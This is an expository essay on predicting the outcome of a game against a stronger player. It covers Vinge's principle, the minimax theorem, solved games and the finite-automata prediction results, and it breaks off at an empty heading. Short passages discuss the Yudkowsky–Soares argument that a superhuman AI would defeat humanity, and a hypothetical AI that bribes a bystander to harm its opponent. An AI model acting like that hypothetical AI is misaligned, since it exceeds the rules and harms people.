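# Predicting the result of a stronger player's game without knowing its moves

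## Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Most of it asks how the players should choose, but it also bears on forecasting a game's result, meaning how the game ends or the average over many rounds. The forecaster may be a poor player, or even the player who is losing. In chess, the result is often easy to forecast even when the moves are not. A beginner watching a world champion play a club member can name the winner with some confidence without being able to predict the champion's next move.

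Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a much-repeated version of the case in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for the title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell these two levels of skill apart. He can guess either player's next move only by looking for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. In believing that Kasparov is the better player, he puts more probability on the class of final positions in which Kasparov has won, and less on draws and wins for Mr. G. That class is vast and vague, but the belief can still turn out false, and the amount of probability he puts on the class reflects how much better he thinks Kasparov is.

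In Yudkowsky's other example, which has no opponent, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict the turn at any intersection, and every turn would have been different if the friend had lived elsewhere, but he still expects to arrive. Most methods of predicting an outcome can also predict the steps that lead to it. An astronomer runs a model of the Solar System forward step by step. If a coin turns over once a minute, we can work out that it will show its starting face after a hundred minutes without following each turn, but we can work out its face at minute 37 the same way. Yudkowsky can predict his arrival without predicting any of the turns if he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

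Some of the essay's readers were unimpressed. One pointed out that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable hole, and nobody calls gravity intelligent. The best reply in that discussion was that anyone who knows the probability of each bounce can calculate which hole the ball will reach, without first assuming where the ball will end up. The probabilities that a weak player gives to each of Kasparov's moves do not add up to a win for Kasparov. To predict the win, the forecaster must also know that Kasparov chooses his moves in order to win. Another reader compared him to a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, the room will stay near 20°C, but nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

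### Vinge's principle

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction author, met the difficulty of predicting a smarter mind's moves in his own writing. He once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story because, he said, neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. "Vinge's law" says that a character cannot be much smarter than the author. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* explains that a more general claim, Vinge's principle, takes its name from this law. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

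Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play as well as it did by making those moves. Weak players cannot play that well, so they cannot predict its move in every position.

The principle rules out predicting every move, but a beginner can still predict many of them, such as the obvious recapture of a queen. It also depends on the predictor's time and equipment. One reader of the Arbital page correctly objected that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and get every move right, which is why the entry specifies prediction without the aid of a machine. Unpredictable moves also don't prove that a program is stronger. A program may baffle people merely because it searches among possibilities that humans handle badly, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes, and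 still be the weaker player overall.

Very simple games are an exception. In tic-tac-toe the first player can always force at least a draw, and most adults know how. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat them when they go first, so the forecaster can predict both sensible moves and the result. In chess nobody knows the best play, so one player can be better than another in ways the weaker one cannot follow.

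### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

It is tempting to think that uncertainty about each move must pile up into uncertainty about the end. Against this Yudkowsky, in *Expected Creative Surprises* (also 2008), imagined a machine that plays by drawing at random from his own guesses about Kasparov's moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* has a version with Deep Blue that is easier to take step by step:

1. On each turn the forecaster gives a probability to every move Deep Blue could legally make. This takes no skill. With 20 legal moves, 5% for each is well calibrated, meaning that things given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time.
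2. Another player, RandomBlue, faces the same position and draws its move from exactly those probabilities.
3. For the next move, therefore, the forecaster expects just the same from both.
4. The forecaster nevertheless expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do far better against RandomBlue.

Suppose that on each turn the forecaster assigns a 5% probability to moves that look like outright blunders, in case Deep Blue has found that one of them is good. RandomBlue will play such a move one time in twenty for no reason, so its chance of getting through 40 moves without one is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. The forecaster gives Deep Blue the same 5% chance of playing such a move, but when Deep Blue does play one, it is probably not a blunder.

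A surprising move should therefore make the forecaster less confident of winning if Deep Blue plays it, and more confident if RandomBlue does. Deep Blue gives each available move *y* a score, EU[*y*], which is its estimate of the chance of winning after that move, and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose the forecaster expected *x* and rated *z* near the bottom, but Deep Blue plays *z*. Then Deep Blue scored *z* higher than *x* and every other move. This means *z* was very likely better than the forecaster thought, though *x* may also have been worse, so the forecaster should now expect a lower chance of winning. RandomBlue draws its moves at random, without comparing scores. If it plays *z*, the forecaster has no reason to rate *z* any higher than before, and should expect a better chance of winning.

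The inference about Deep Blue is only probable, because the scores are estimates and an engine's strange move is occasionally a mistake. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish, an engine that easily beats any human, evaluated as wins because of an advantage in pieces.

There is something odd about all this. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken given the moves before it:

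P(m₁, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

The moves determine who wins, so a forecaster who assigns two players the same move probabilities at every point, against the same opponent, should also assign them the same probability of winning. A logically omniscient forecaster, one who knows every consequence of what they already know, would do so. They could work through every possible continuation in advance and calculate the same figure for both players. No human can do this, because there are too many continuations. A human forecaster believes that Deep Blue will win because of its record and design, and cannot check that belief against the move probabilities. The belief can conflict with those probabilities only because the forecaster cannot compute what they imply.

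One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post argued that RandomBlue would be a formidable player if it drew its moves from Kasparov's probabilities for his own moves instead of the forecaster's. If Kasparov improved until he had solved chess, he would assign 100% to the right move every time, and the random copy would play exactly as well as he did. RandomBlue's weakness therefore comes from the forecaster's ignorance of chess, and the random draw does little more than reveal it.

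### Three ways for a move to be unknown

In the chess cases, the forecaster can't predict the moves but sees each one as soon as it is played. A forecaster knows even less when the moves are hidden. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess, the players see only their own pieces, and an umpire announces captures and checks. A player can't learn from a surprising move because they never see the opponent's moves.

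The forecaster's list may also omit some moves entirely. *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a competent human, unless it can turn its transistors into a radio, reach the Internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. A forecaster who has listed only the nine squares has given that no probability. The reasoning about RandomBlue has the same limit, because it assigns probability only to legal moves.

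### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which contends that AI more capable than humans would cause human extinction. They argue that people would lose to such an AI as they lose to Stockfish, in a way they could not have specified beforehand. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, in the book's online supplement, uses Stockfish 17 as the example. Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict its moves, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. In a footnote, they explain surprise by saying that the rules of chess determine an immense structure of possible games, which nobody, including Stockfish, knows in full. The better player knows more about that structure, so when the better player makes an unexpected move, the weaker player learns of a consequence they had missed.

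The printed book discusses this kind of prediction in terms of what it calls easy and hard calls. *Book Review* quotes a passage saying that it is hard to predict when someone will develop a technology, but relatively easy to predict that somebody will eventually build what physics permits. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two everyday examples from the introduction: a lottery ticket will not win, and an ice cube dropped in hot water will melt, though nobody can trace the molecules. These examples are like the pinball one. The ice melts because almost all paths lead to melted ice. Stockfish's wins can't be explained this way, because a player who picked blindly among the same legal moves would lose to any competent opponent. The prediction that Stockfish will win depends on how it selects its moves, so the ice cube does little to support it beyond showing that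 one can know an outcome without knowing the path to it. Whether the chess case applies to wider conflicts is a separate dispute.

### Some terms, and what "stronger" means

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, what each knows when choosing, and a payoff to each for every possible ending. Chess and auctions are both games in this sense. A payoff is a number showing how good an ending is for a player, such as 1 for a win at chess, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These payoffs make chess zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan, with a choice for every situation that could arise. "Always play rock" is a strategy for rock-paper-scissors, but "attack on the king's side" is not one for chess because it leaves most choices open.

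A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, the position on the board is common knowledge between two players who can see each other looking at it. A solution concept is a rule that picks out which strategies or results to expect. The most familiar is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, when everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left.

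"Stronger" needs more care, because there are three ways to measure it.

- **Results against a pool of opponents.** Chess uses the Elo rating, named for Arpad Elo. A lead of 200 points, according to the slides *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, means an expected score of about 75%.
- **Exploitability.** This is how much worse than the value of the game (the expected payoff when both sides play optimally) a strategy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0. "Always rock" loses 1 a round to "always paper", so its exploitability is 1. Picking each sign a third of the time, at random, has exploitability 0.
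- **Memory and computation.** An engine that examines a million positions before each move has more computation than one that examines a thousand.

Even in rock paper scissors, a strategy can get good results against a pool of opponents and still be easy to exploit. Suppose the opponents play scissors 60% of the time, and rock and paper 20% each. Against them, "always rock" wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, for an average of 0.4 a round, while the random player averages 0. "Always rock" gets the best results against this pool, though no strategy in the game is more exploitable. A supercomputer playing "always rock" also does no better than a child playing it. Something similar is possible in chess. If an engine always gives the same reply to the same position, and some sequence of moves beats it, then a beginner who has memorised that sequence will win every time, whatever the engine's rating.

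### What the forecast takes for granted

The confident forecast about Kasparov assumes that the forecaster knows the rules and the stronger player's goal, that the gap in strength is real, and that the starting position is not hopeless for the stronger player. Any of these four assumptions can fail while the others hold. To test them, a forecaster has to work out what result each side can guarantee, estimate the gap in strength, adjust for the starting position, allow for hidden or unlisted moves, and identify the stronger player's goal.

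The bribed bystander shows how the rules can fail. The prediction also depends on the gap in skill. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal reports an estimated 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish, and thinks the true chance is even lower, roughly that of stumbling on a bug in the code. Kasparov's advantage over Mr. G is smaller, so Mr. G will draw some games and win a few. titotal also notes that he could obviously win if Stockfish had only a king. A lone king cannot give checkmate, so Stockfish could not win that game however well it played. Chess players use the term "odds" for the handicaps between these extremes, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

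The premise about the player's aims is the easiest to overlook. Yudkowsky says he knows Kasparov's motivations within the confines of the board, which is a fair assumption about a professional in a serious game. If a champion had taken money to lose, a beginner would find the moves just as hard to predict and would wrongly predict a win. According to *Book Review*, the book says that Stockfish "wants" to win and sets aside the question of what wanting is. That is reasonable for an engine whose moves lead to wins so regularly. It describes what the engine's choices tend to bring about in chess, but a record of chess games cannot show what a system's choices would tend to bring about elsewhere.

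## Working out what the game guarantees each side

A forecaster can start with the rules, before knowing anything about the players. In some games one side can secure a certain result however the other plays, as the first player in tic-tac-toe can always get at least a draw. Such a guarantee holds against a champion as well as a beginner, so it is the safest part of any forecast.

### Zermelo and games like chess

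In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is probably the first formal theorem about games. He asked whether the value of a chess position can be defined mathematically, without relying on psychological notions such as the "perfect player". *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) translates the paper and sets out its argument. A position is winning for White if White can force checkmate however Black plays. If White can't force checkmate but can put off defeat forever, the game is a draw. If White can do neither, Black can force a win.

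In every position, including the starting one, White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. This is now called Zermelo's theorem. It covers any finite game without chance in which two players with opposed interests take turns and see everything that has happened.

Zermelo cared more about how long a forced win could take. He argued that it never needs more moves than there are positions, because a player who reaches the same position twice could have made the later, winning moves the first time. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig objected that Black might not play the same way both times. His compatriot László Kalmár fixed this gap in a 1928–29 paper, which also stated the three classes clearly. According to a UCLA chronology of game theory (2017), Kalmár also gave the first proof of the three-way result.

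Textbooks now usually prove the theorem by backward induction, a method that Schwalbe and Walker did not find in Zermelo's paper. It works like this:

1. Label every finished position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.
2. Take the positions one move from the end. If the player to move can reach a position labelled as their own win, give this position the same label. If they can't, but can reach a draw, label it a draw. Otherwise label it a win for the opponent.
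3. Repeat, one move further back each time, until the starting position has a label.

Anyone with enough patience can carry this out for a small game, but chess has far too many positions. The theorem proves that the starting position in chess has a label, although nobody yet knows which one. Zermelo noted that the question was open, and thought that chess would cease to be a game at all if somebody answered it.

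### Von Neumann's minimax theorem

Backward induction doesn't work if the players choose at the same time or hide their cards. In rock-paper-scissors no single sign is safe, because each loses to another. A player can avoid this weakness by choosing at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The opponent may work out the probabilities but still can't know the next choice.

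John von Neumann (1928) proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a definite value if the players can use mixed strategies. Émile Borel had posed the problem, and according to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* he also communicated the first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris.

To state the theorem, write the game as a table *A*. Each row is a strategy for one player, whom we can call Row, each column is a strategy for the other, Column, and each entry is what Row wins and Column loses. If Row chooses among the rows with probabilities *x* and Column among the columns with probabilities *y*, Row's expected payoff is xᵀAy. This is the average of the entries, each weighted by the chance that it comes up. The theorem is then:

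max over *x* of (min over *y* of xᵀAy) = min over *y* of (max over *x* of xᵀAy) = V

Suppose Row picks a mix first and Column replies in whatever way is worst for Row. The highest payoff Row can guarantee is Row's security level. (Textbook chapters on a University of Washington course page call it the safety value, and a mix that achieves it a safety strategy.) Now suppose Column picks first and Row replies. Column can then hold Row's payoff down to some lowest amount. Von Neumann proved that this amount equals Row's security level, even though Row now knows Column's mix before replying, which can only help Row. The common amount V is the value of the game.

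Chess fits the same scheme if each row and column is a complete plan for the whole game. Its value V must be 1, 0 or −1, and neither side needs to randomise. The theorem doesn't extend to every zero-sum game with infinitely many strategies, because some have no value, and games that are not zero-sum need other tools.

### A small game worked through

Suppose Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right, and Row receives:

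| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | 1 |

Without randomising, the best result Row can guarantee is −1, by choosing Top, since Bottom might bring −2. Column can hold Row to at most 1 by choosing Right, since Left might give Row 3. So far, the forecaster knows only these two guarantees, which leave a wide gap from −1 to 1.

If Row plays Top with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against Left and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Right. Raising *p* helps against Left and hurts against Right, so Row's worst-case expected payoff is highest when the two are equal. That happens at p = 3/7, where both are 1/7.

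Column's calculation is similar. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row expects 4q − 1 from Top and 1 − 3q from Bottom. These are equal at q = 2/7, where both are 1/7. Row can therefore guarantee an average of 1/7 by playing Top with probability 3/7 and Bottom with probability 4/7. Column can hold Row to an average of 1/7 by playing Left with probability 2/7 and Right with probability 5/7, so the value of the game is 1/7.

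The forecast of 1/7 is for Row's average payoff per round. Each round pays 3, 1, −1 or −2, and nobody can predict which. If both sides use their optimal mixes, Row will be behind after 100 rounds about one time in six. After 10,000 rounds, Row's average will almost always lie between 0.1 and 0.2. More rounds make the forecast of the average more accurate, but they don't make the next round any easier to predict.

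### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose that Row is the stronger player. Write x* for Row's optimal mix and y* for Column's. The theorem then gives a floor and a ceiling for the stronger player's expected payoff:

- **Floor:** if the stronger player uses x*, it gets at least V, whatever the weaker player does.
- **Ceiling:** if the weaker player uses y*, the stronger player gets at most V, whatever it does.

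A forecaster needs very different assumptions to rely on each of these guarantees. The ceiling depends only on how the weaker player plays, so it holds whatever the opponent's skill or aims. A weaker player who knows an optimal strategy can enforce the ceiling by using it.

The floor depends on the stronger player being able to find an optimal strategy and trying to get the payoff in the table. A champion bribed to lose may be able to play x* but choose not to, in which case only the ceiling still applies. Forecasting that the stronger player will get no more than V therefore requires one assumption, about the weaker player. Forecasting that it will reach V also requires assumptions about the stronger player's competence and objective.

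In the small game, Column's optimal mix fixes Row's average result exactly instead of only putting a ceiling on it. Against that mix, Top earns 3 × 2/7 − 5/7 = 1/7, and Bottom earns −2 × 2/7 + 5/7 = 1/7. Row gets 1/7 on average even if Row is trying to lose, so a forecaster who knows that Column is playing optimally can predict Row's average result without knowing anything about Row. In most games, the weaker player's good moves only limit how much the stronger player can win. In chess, for example, the stronger player can still lose on purpose by resigning.

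The weaker player can rely on this guarantee only if two conditions hold. The table must list every strategy the stronger player really has, and it leaves out ones like bribing a bystander. The weaker player must also know y*, and in any game hard enough to be interesting, they usually don't. In chess, for example, nobody knows a strategy that is certain to hold a perfect opponent to the value.

### Mistakes that optimal play leaves alone

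Suppose Column plays Left and Right half the time each, instead of 2/7 and 5/7. Top then earns Row (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, and Bottom earns (−2 + 1)/2 = −1/2, so Row's best reply is to play Top every time. Column's exploitability is the amount by which Row's average payoff from that reply exceeds the game's value, which is 1 − 1/7 = 6/7.

Yet if Row sticks to the optimal mix, Row still earns 3/7 × 1 + 4/7 × (−1/2) = 1/7, and so gains nothing from Column's large mistake.

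Row's average payoff doesn't depend on how often Column plays Left or Right, because we chose *p* to give Row the same payoff against both. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2026) give the general rule that an optimal strategy earns exactly the game's value against every option the opponent's optimal strategy sometimes uses. It can earn more only when the opponent does something an optimal player would never do.

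If Column also has a third option, Pass, which gives Row 2 whether Row plays Top or Bottom, the value of the game is still 1/7, because Column can choose never to pass. If Column does pass, Row gets 2 while playing the optimal mix. A player who plays optimally therefore gains from an opponent's outright blunders without looking for them, but gains nothing extra when the opponent plays sensible options in the wrong proportions.

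To earn 1 a round from the half-and-half player, Row has to play Top every time instead of the optimal mix. This is risky because if Column notices and switches to Right, Row will earn −1 a round, 8/7 below the game's value. Students are asked in the Edinburgh notes whether they would still play the safe strategy if they were convinced that the opponent was an idiot. The answer depends on how convinced they are and whether the opponent might learn.

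A forecaster who knows only that the stronger player is perfect and the weaker one is bad can't tell how large the win will be. In this game it could be 1/7 or 1 per round, depending on whether the stronger player adapts.

### What solved games show

Researchers have worked out the value of several games that people play competitively. They distinguish three senses of "solved". A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know its value from the starting position but not necessarily how to achieve it. For example, the connection game Hex is known to be a win for the first player on large boards, but nobody knows the winning strategy. A game is weakly solved if we also know a strategy for each side that achieves the value from the start. It is strongly solved if we know the value of every legal position and how to achieve it.

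Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues solved checkers (*Checkers Is Solved*, 2007), and Takizawa solved Othello on the standard board (*Othello is Solved*, 2023). In both games, the players see the whole board. Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced a solution to a game with hidden cards (*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, 2015), the two-player form of Texas hold'em in which the size and number of bets are fixed. Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind, the basic stake, per hand.

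| Game | Value | Sense of "solved" | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Draw | Weakly | A database of 39 trillion endgame positions and a search of about 10¹⁴ more, between 1989 and 2007 |
| Othello | Draw | Weakly | About 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions searched, on a supercomputer |
| Heads-up limit hold'em | The dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand | Essentially weakly | 900 core-years, spread over 68.5 days |

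The checkers team used backward induction to work out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the team could leave most of them out because proving that Black can't lose requires considering every move White might make but only one good reply to each. The proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

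Takizawa used a broadly similar method for Othello. He estimated the value of nearly three million early positions, picked 2,587 that would together prove a draw if the estimates for them were right, and then checked those estimates by solving about 1.5 billion later positions. Hardware or code errors are possible in calculations this large. Schaeffer and colleagues had some of their calculations independently verified, and Takizawa published his software so that others could repeat the work. Leading players of both games had already expected a draw.

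Neither solution guarantees that a player using it can exploit a mistake. If one side blunders at checkers, the proof may not show the other side how to win, because establishing the draw didn't require that information. Takizawa guarantees that his program will never lose, but not that it will take advantage of a blunder. He suggests calling a game "semi-strongly solved" when software always finds the best move, and leaves that for future work.

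Poker needed a different definition, because its value is an average and the computed strategy is only approximate. Bowling and colleagues' strategy for the dealer guarantees an average of at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and their strategy for the other seat holds any dealer to at most 89.7, so the dealer's value lies between those two figures. Averaged over the two seats, the strategy's exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

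They call this "essentially" solved because a human lifetime of play would be too short to expose the error. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, every day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Luck makes the result of a single hand vary by around five big blinds, so even if this player always made the best possible reply and had an edge of about one thousandth of a big blind per hand, they would still have a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

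### Exploitability at the poker table

An extended version of the paper, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, reports what happened when the finished program, Cepheus, played weaker opponents. The matches against earlier programs used each deal twice with the seats swapped, so a perfect player would break even against Cepheus, or very nearly. These are three of the results, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

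| Program | Loses to its worst possible opponent | Loses to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |

Professionals commonly hope to win about 50 from a weaker player, so Hyperborean 2009 was extremely exploitable. Cepheus won only 18.9 from it, about 4% of what the ideal opponent would have won. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its 2008 predecessor had, though it was much easier to exploit. Its developers had used a technique that allowed a more detailed model of the game but gave no guarantee about exploitability. A forecaster who had seen only the results against Cepheus would have thought the 2009 program was harder to exploit than the 2008 one.

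Cepheus did much better against people. Visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million hands and lost an average of 169.9 thousandths a hand. Many left early, so Bowling and colleagues looked separately at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They ranked these players on half of their hands and measured losses on the other half, so that lucky players wouldn't be mistaken for skilled ones. The bottom fifth lost 225 a hand. The top fifth lost 87, more than any of the earlier programs lost.

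The rule about blunders probably explains this. Cepheus does not study its opponents, so it wins only when they choose a poor reply to optimal play. People seem to do this often. Most of Hyperborean 2009's weaknesses must have been of the half-and-half sort, which only an opponent looking for them would have punished.

### Why a drawn game can still have a winner

Most strong chess players expect perfect play to lead to a draw, but nobody has proved it, and a proof may be a long way off. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, compared with 5 × 10²⁰ for checkers. Takizawa thinks chess might be the next big game to be solved, but that this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines.

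Suppose the game's value is a draw, meaning that optimal play by both sides leads to a draw. It would still be a mistake to predict a draw between a champion and a novice, because the novice won't play optimally. The ceiling holds the champion to a draw only against optimal play. Even if the champion played perfectly, the floor would guarantee only a draw or better, so the forecaster can't use the value alone to choose between a draw and a win.

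Which result occurs depends on the players' abilities. A novice who makes a losing mistake on one move in ten has only about a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 moves without one. The champion then has to notice and exploit the mistake, which champions generally do. When several moves keep the draw, the guarantees don't distinguish between them, but a champion tends to choose the one that gives the opponent the most chances to go wrong. A program that had only weakly solved chess might choose a different one and let the novice draw.

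Knowing that a game is a draw under perfect play is little help in predicting results between real players. In checkers, either side can force a draw from the starting position, so a player loses only by making a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and in 1992 he narrowly won a title match against Chinook, the program that Schaeffer's team had built. Strong players can even win from positions that are lost against perfect play, and in chess they often do so after giving a beginner odds of a knight.

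## How far extra memory and computation can push the result

A weaker player who can carry out an optimal strategy holds any opponent to the value of the game. That strategy may require memory, computation or random choices, and a weaker player can run short of these when the game is repeated many times. The forecaster then needs to know how much stronger the opponent must be to beat the value. If the players differ only in memory, a modest advantage gains the stronger player almost nothing in the long run, while an exponential advantage can gain nearly everything.

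The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The stronger player wins 1 from the weaker player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, so it wins whenever it guesses the weaker player's choice. The game's value is 0, because either player can secure an average of 0 by tossing the coin. If the stronger player could see each choice in advance, it would win 1 every round. The forecast for a long match between good players is therefore between 0 and 1 a round.

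### Players with a fixed number of states

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, which are its only memory. It starts in one particular state. Each state has a choice, heads or tails, and a rule for choosing the next state based on what the opponent has just shown.

For example, an automaton that shows the opposite of the opponent's last coin needs two states, one for heads and one for tails. If it starts with heads, an opponent who alternates between heads and tails, also starting with heads, will match it every time. There are (2k²)ᵏ ways to build an automaton with *k* states for this game, which comes to 64 for two states and about 10¹⁸⁵ for fifty.

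A player may pick its automaton at random before the match, but the automaton then runs deterministically. If the weaker player could randomize in every round, one state would be enough to secure the value against any opponent. For this reason, Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (1997), calls the theory of zero-sum games that allow such randomization trivial.

A match between two deterministic automata, one with *k* states and the other with *m*, has only *km* possible pairs of states, so it must eventually settle into a cycle of at most *km* rounds. The forecast for a very long match is the average result over that cycle.

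### When extra memory gains nothing

In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991; journal version 1993), Ben-Porath asked how many states a player needs to profit from an opponent who has only *k*. He proved that in every two-player zero-sum game, if the stronger player's number of states *m* grows so slowly that (ln *m*)/*k* tends to 0 as *k* grows, the average payoff under optimal play tends to the value of a single round. Any fixed power of *k*, such as *k*³, meets this condition, so a player with polynomially more states gains nothing in the limit.

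To defend itself, the weaker player tosses a fair coin *k* times before the match and then shows those *k* results in a repeating loop, using one state for each. At the start of each loop, the stronger player's automaton is in one of its *m* states, and that state determines how it responds throughout the loop. For any one starting state, the chance of averaging more than ε a round against *k* fair tosses is at most e^(−ε²k/2). The chance that at least one of the *m* states would do so is therefore at most *m*e^(−ε²k/2). If *m* is k³, this bound still tends to 0 as *k* grows, because the exponential shrinks faster than k³ grows.

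Suppose the weaker player has 50 states and the stronger player has 50³ = 125,000. The stronger player can record the first 11 tosses of the loop, which have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible outcomes, and track its place among the 50 positions. This takes 2,048 × 50 = 102,400 states, plus about 2,000 more while it is recording. The stronger player then wins those 11 rounds in every loop and breaks even on average in the other 39, for an average of 11/50 = 0.22 a round.

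That gain is substantial, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as *k* grows without limit. If the weaker player had a million states and the stronger player a million cubed, the same method would record only 39 tosses out of a million and gain about 0.00004 a round. A forecaster comparing two particular machines therefore can't get the answer from the theorem alone.

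Memory can also replace randomness. Neyman proved that a player with many more than *m* log *m* states can choose a fixed loop of moves that secures approximately the value of the game against every opponent with *m* states. The loop is too long and irregular for these opponents to exploit. He also reports a theorem by Lehrer (1988), similar to Ben-Porath's, about players who remember only the last few rounds.

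### When the stronger player can predict almost every move

Ben-Porath also showed that a large enough automaton can beat every *k*-state opponent. The automaton he constructed identifies the opponent's automaton from its behaviour and then plays the best replies to it. It needs up to *k* states for each automaton the opponent might be using, which comes to more than 10¹⁸⁶ states when *k* is 50.

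Neyman found a much cheaper method, which searches at random for a sequence that works. In matching pennies, the stronger player's automaton contains a long list of random sequences, each made up of *k* guesses. It runs as follows:

1. Play the first sequence on the list, guess by guess.
2. After a wrong guess, drop the sequence and start the next one.
3. If all *k* guesses are right, jump back to a point in the same sequence, which the player picked at random before the match, and continue from there. Do this each time the end comes round.

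Each sequence has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being entirely right. While the guesses are right, the stronger player's coin always matches the weaker player's, so the weaker player's current state determines its next one. Because the weaker player has only *k* states, it must be repeating a cycle of states by the end of the sequence. For at least one of the *k* possible return points, the weaker player is therefore in the same state as before. If the jump goes to that point, the weaker player repeats the same choices, the guesses are right again, and the stronger player wins every round from then on.

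Each sequence on the list therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/(k × 2ᵏ). If the list is several times longer than k × 2ᵏ, at least one sequence will almost certainly succeed. A weaker player with *k* states cannot avoid being caught in a loop, even if it knows that the stronger player is searching this way.

When *k* is 50, 2ᵏ is about 1.1 quadrillion, or nine billion times as large as k³. The search needs even more than 2ᵏ states, because the list has to contain several times k × 2ᵏ sequences of *k* guesses each. The extra factor of k² makes little difference to the rate of growth, so 2.001ᵏ states are enough for large *k*.

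In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) found how many states the stronger player needs in any two-player zero-sum game to do about as well as if it saw each move in advance. If the weaker player has *k* states, the stronger player needs about *a*ᵏ, where *a* is the number of actions available to whichever player has fewer. Against a 50-state player in rock-paper-scissors, where each player has three actions, that is 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³ states. In the small game worked through earlier, reaching this threshold would raise Row's average from the game's value, 1/7, to nearly 1, which is what Row gets if Column has to choose first.

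Prediction worsens gradually below the threshold. In matching pennies, 1.999ᵏ states still give an average very close to 1. Neyman and Spencer saved these states by letting the stronger player keep a sequence with a few wrong guesses. Many more sequences are then good enough, so the list can be shorter. But with 1.9ᵏ states, the average stays below 1 by some fixed amount, no matter how large *k* becomes.

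Nobody has a general formula for partial prediction between these extremes. Neyman (2006), in *Recent developments in learning and competition with finite automata*, gives one for a weaker player that can't observe the stronger player's moves. Suppose the stronger player has 2^(θk) states, with θ between 0 and 1. For matching pennies, the formula reduces to finding the share of wrong guesses, δ, that satisfies

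1 − H(δ) = θ, where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If θ is 1/2, δ is about 0.11, so the stronger player guesses right 89% of the time and averages 0.78 a round. Remembering an approximate version of the whole sequence is better than remembering half of the tosses exactly and guessing the rest, which would average only 0.5.

| Stronger player's states | When *k* = 50 | Average per round as *k* grows |
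|---|---|---|
| k³ | 125,000 | 0 |
| 2^(k/2) | About 34 million | 0.78, if the weaker player can't see its moves |
| 2ᵏ | About 1.1 quadrillion | 1 |

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studied the same game under another name but required a single automaton to beat every *k*-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds. Such an automaton needs at least about 2ᵏ states, and 2ᵏ times some polynomial in *k* is enough. Makarov withdrew the paper after a reviewer pointed out that others had already proved its main results in more general form. His lower bound is compatible with the near-perfect play possible with 1.999ᵏ states, because he allowed no mistakes after some point.

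### How long it takes to outguess an opponent

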